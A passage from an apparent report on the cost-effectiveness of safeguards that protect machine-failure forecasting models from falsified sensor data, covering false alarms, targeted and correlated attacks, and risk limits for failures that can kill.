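However, the example ignores false alarms, which the check is better at stopping than missed failures. If the only defence is a fixed range of plausible forecasts, an attacker with one false window could cause a false alarm in 52.9 per cent of healthy windows, compared with 4.6 per cent under the history check. If nearly all 1,000 machines are healthy, a one-day attack on the whole fleet could trigger about 529 unnecessary jobs without the check and 46 with it. At $200 a job, the difference is almost $97,000, so the savings from five such days would pay for a year of daily checks. The actual saving would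 be smaller, because a planner would surely stop ordering jobs before reaching 529.

The labour cost is uncertain too. The 2.7 per cent rate covers engines of all ages, but the check sent 8 per cent of decisions to a person among engines that had already begun to wear, so an older fleet would cost more to protect. An attacker can also raise the cost with false readings designed to trigger the check. In Arunkumar and colleagues' study, these readings cost $43 per decision in planners' time, which would be $43,000 a day for this fleet.

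Making the check more sensitive gives poor value against a patient attacker. With the five-forecast history, the more sensitive setting cut this attacker's false alarms by only about nine percentage points but raised the cost from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision, an extra $2.2 million a year for the fleet.

### Why averages understate deliberate harm

An average cost per failure suits accidental faults, which aren't aimed at particular machines, but an attacker can target the ones where a failure costs the most. Suppose a failure costs $20,000 on 990 of 1,000 machines and $3.02 million on the other ten. The average is still $50,000, but an attacker who chooses one of the ten does about 60 times that much damage.

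The defender can also run the daily check on only those ten machines, which costs about $4,400 a year. If they fail as often as the others, an average of 0.2 begin to fail each year, and the same attack adds 0.027 failures, which cost about $82,000. The check pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above about 5 per cent a year, whereas a daily check on the whole fleet never does at the average price.

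If an attacker could hide every warning on the ten machines, the extra failures would cost about $544,000 a year. With a 5 per cent chance of such an attack, a safeguard that prevented all the loss would be worth about $2,700 a year per machine. A patient attacker might still defeat the check, so a separately wired trip or a regular inspection may be a better use of the money.

An attacker can also choose when to attack. A power station loses more from a failed pump during a cold spell than on a mild night, and even more while the standby pump is being overhauled. Kortmann (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, found a related effect in factories that schedule production using electricity price forecasts. The harm from falsified forecasts depended on the direction of the changes as well as their size.

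The most serious problem with averages is that they don't account for attacks that affect many machines at once. Suppose a station has four pumps and needs three. If each pump is out of service on 1 per cent of days, independently of the others, at least two will be out on about one day in 1,700. But if an attacker hides wear in all four, none gets repaired, and their failures are no longer independent. Two failures that would cost $50,000 each on separate occasions might cost millions if they happen together and stop the station. Pumps with the same fault can also need the only spare part or qualified crew at the same time. A single false pattern worked on most of the simulated engines in the experiment by Basak and colleagues, so attacking a second machine may take little extra effort.

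Even without an attacker, an average calculated from past failures can leave out the largest losses. If one bearing failure in 10,000 cost $2.2 billion and the rest cost $50,000, the true average would be about $270,000. An operator with records of 2,000 failures would have an 82 per cent chance of never having seen the expensive kind, in which case it would estimate the average at $50,000. In the fleet example, whether the daily check seems worth buying depends on which of these averages the operator uses.

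### Failures that can kill

Governments put a price on reducing the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. This "value of a statistical life" reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not what a particular person is worth. The US Coast Guard explains that an earlier value of $13.2 million corresponded to a person paying $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The Coast Guard also tells its economists not to call a regulation justified on the basis of such sums alone.

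Adding this value to the cost of a failure can have little effect on the threshold for intervening. If one failure in 10,000 killed 16 people, as the G-REDL accident did, the deaths would add 16 × $14.2 million / 10,000, or about $23,000, to the average cost. The threshold would fall only from 0.4 to about 0.3 per cent. But the value is meant for small risks spread across a large population, and an attacker who picked that aircraft would concentrate the risk on the people aboard. The calculation also needs a probability of attack, which nobody can estimate well from a public record with no confirmed cases.

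A limit on risk avoids that problem. Suppose an operator will accept at most one fatal failure per 100,000 machine-years, and a dangerous part begins to fail once per 1,000 machine-years. The safeguards together may then miss at most one failing part in 100. If the model misses one in ten, and an inspection independently misses one in ten, the operator just meets the limit. If an attack makes the model miss every failing part, only the inspection remains, and the risk rises to ten times the limit.

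The operator should therefore require the inspection, or another safeguard outside the monitoring pipeline, to meet the limit on its own. The operator then doesn't need to estimate how likely an attack is, and can still use costs to choose between safeguards that meet the limit. But meeting a strict limit can cost a great deal for a tiny reduction in risk, when the same money might save more lives elsewhere. Operators therefore have good reason to set such limits only for machines that can kill, and to use the cost rule for the rest.
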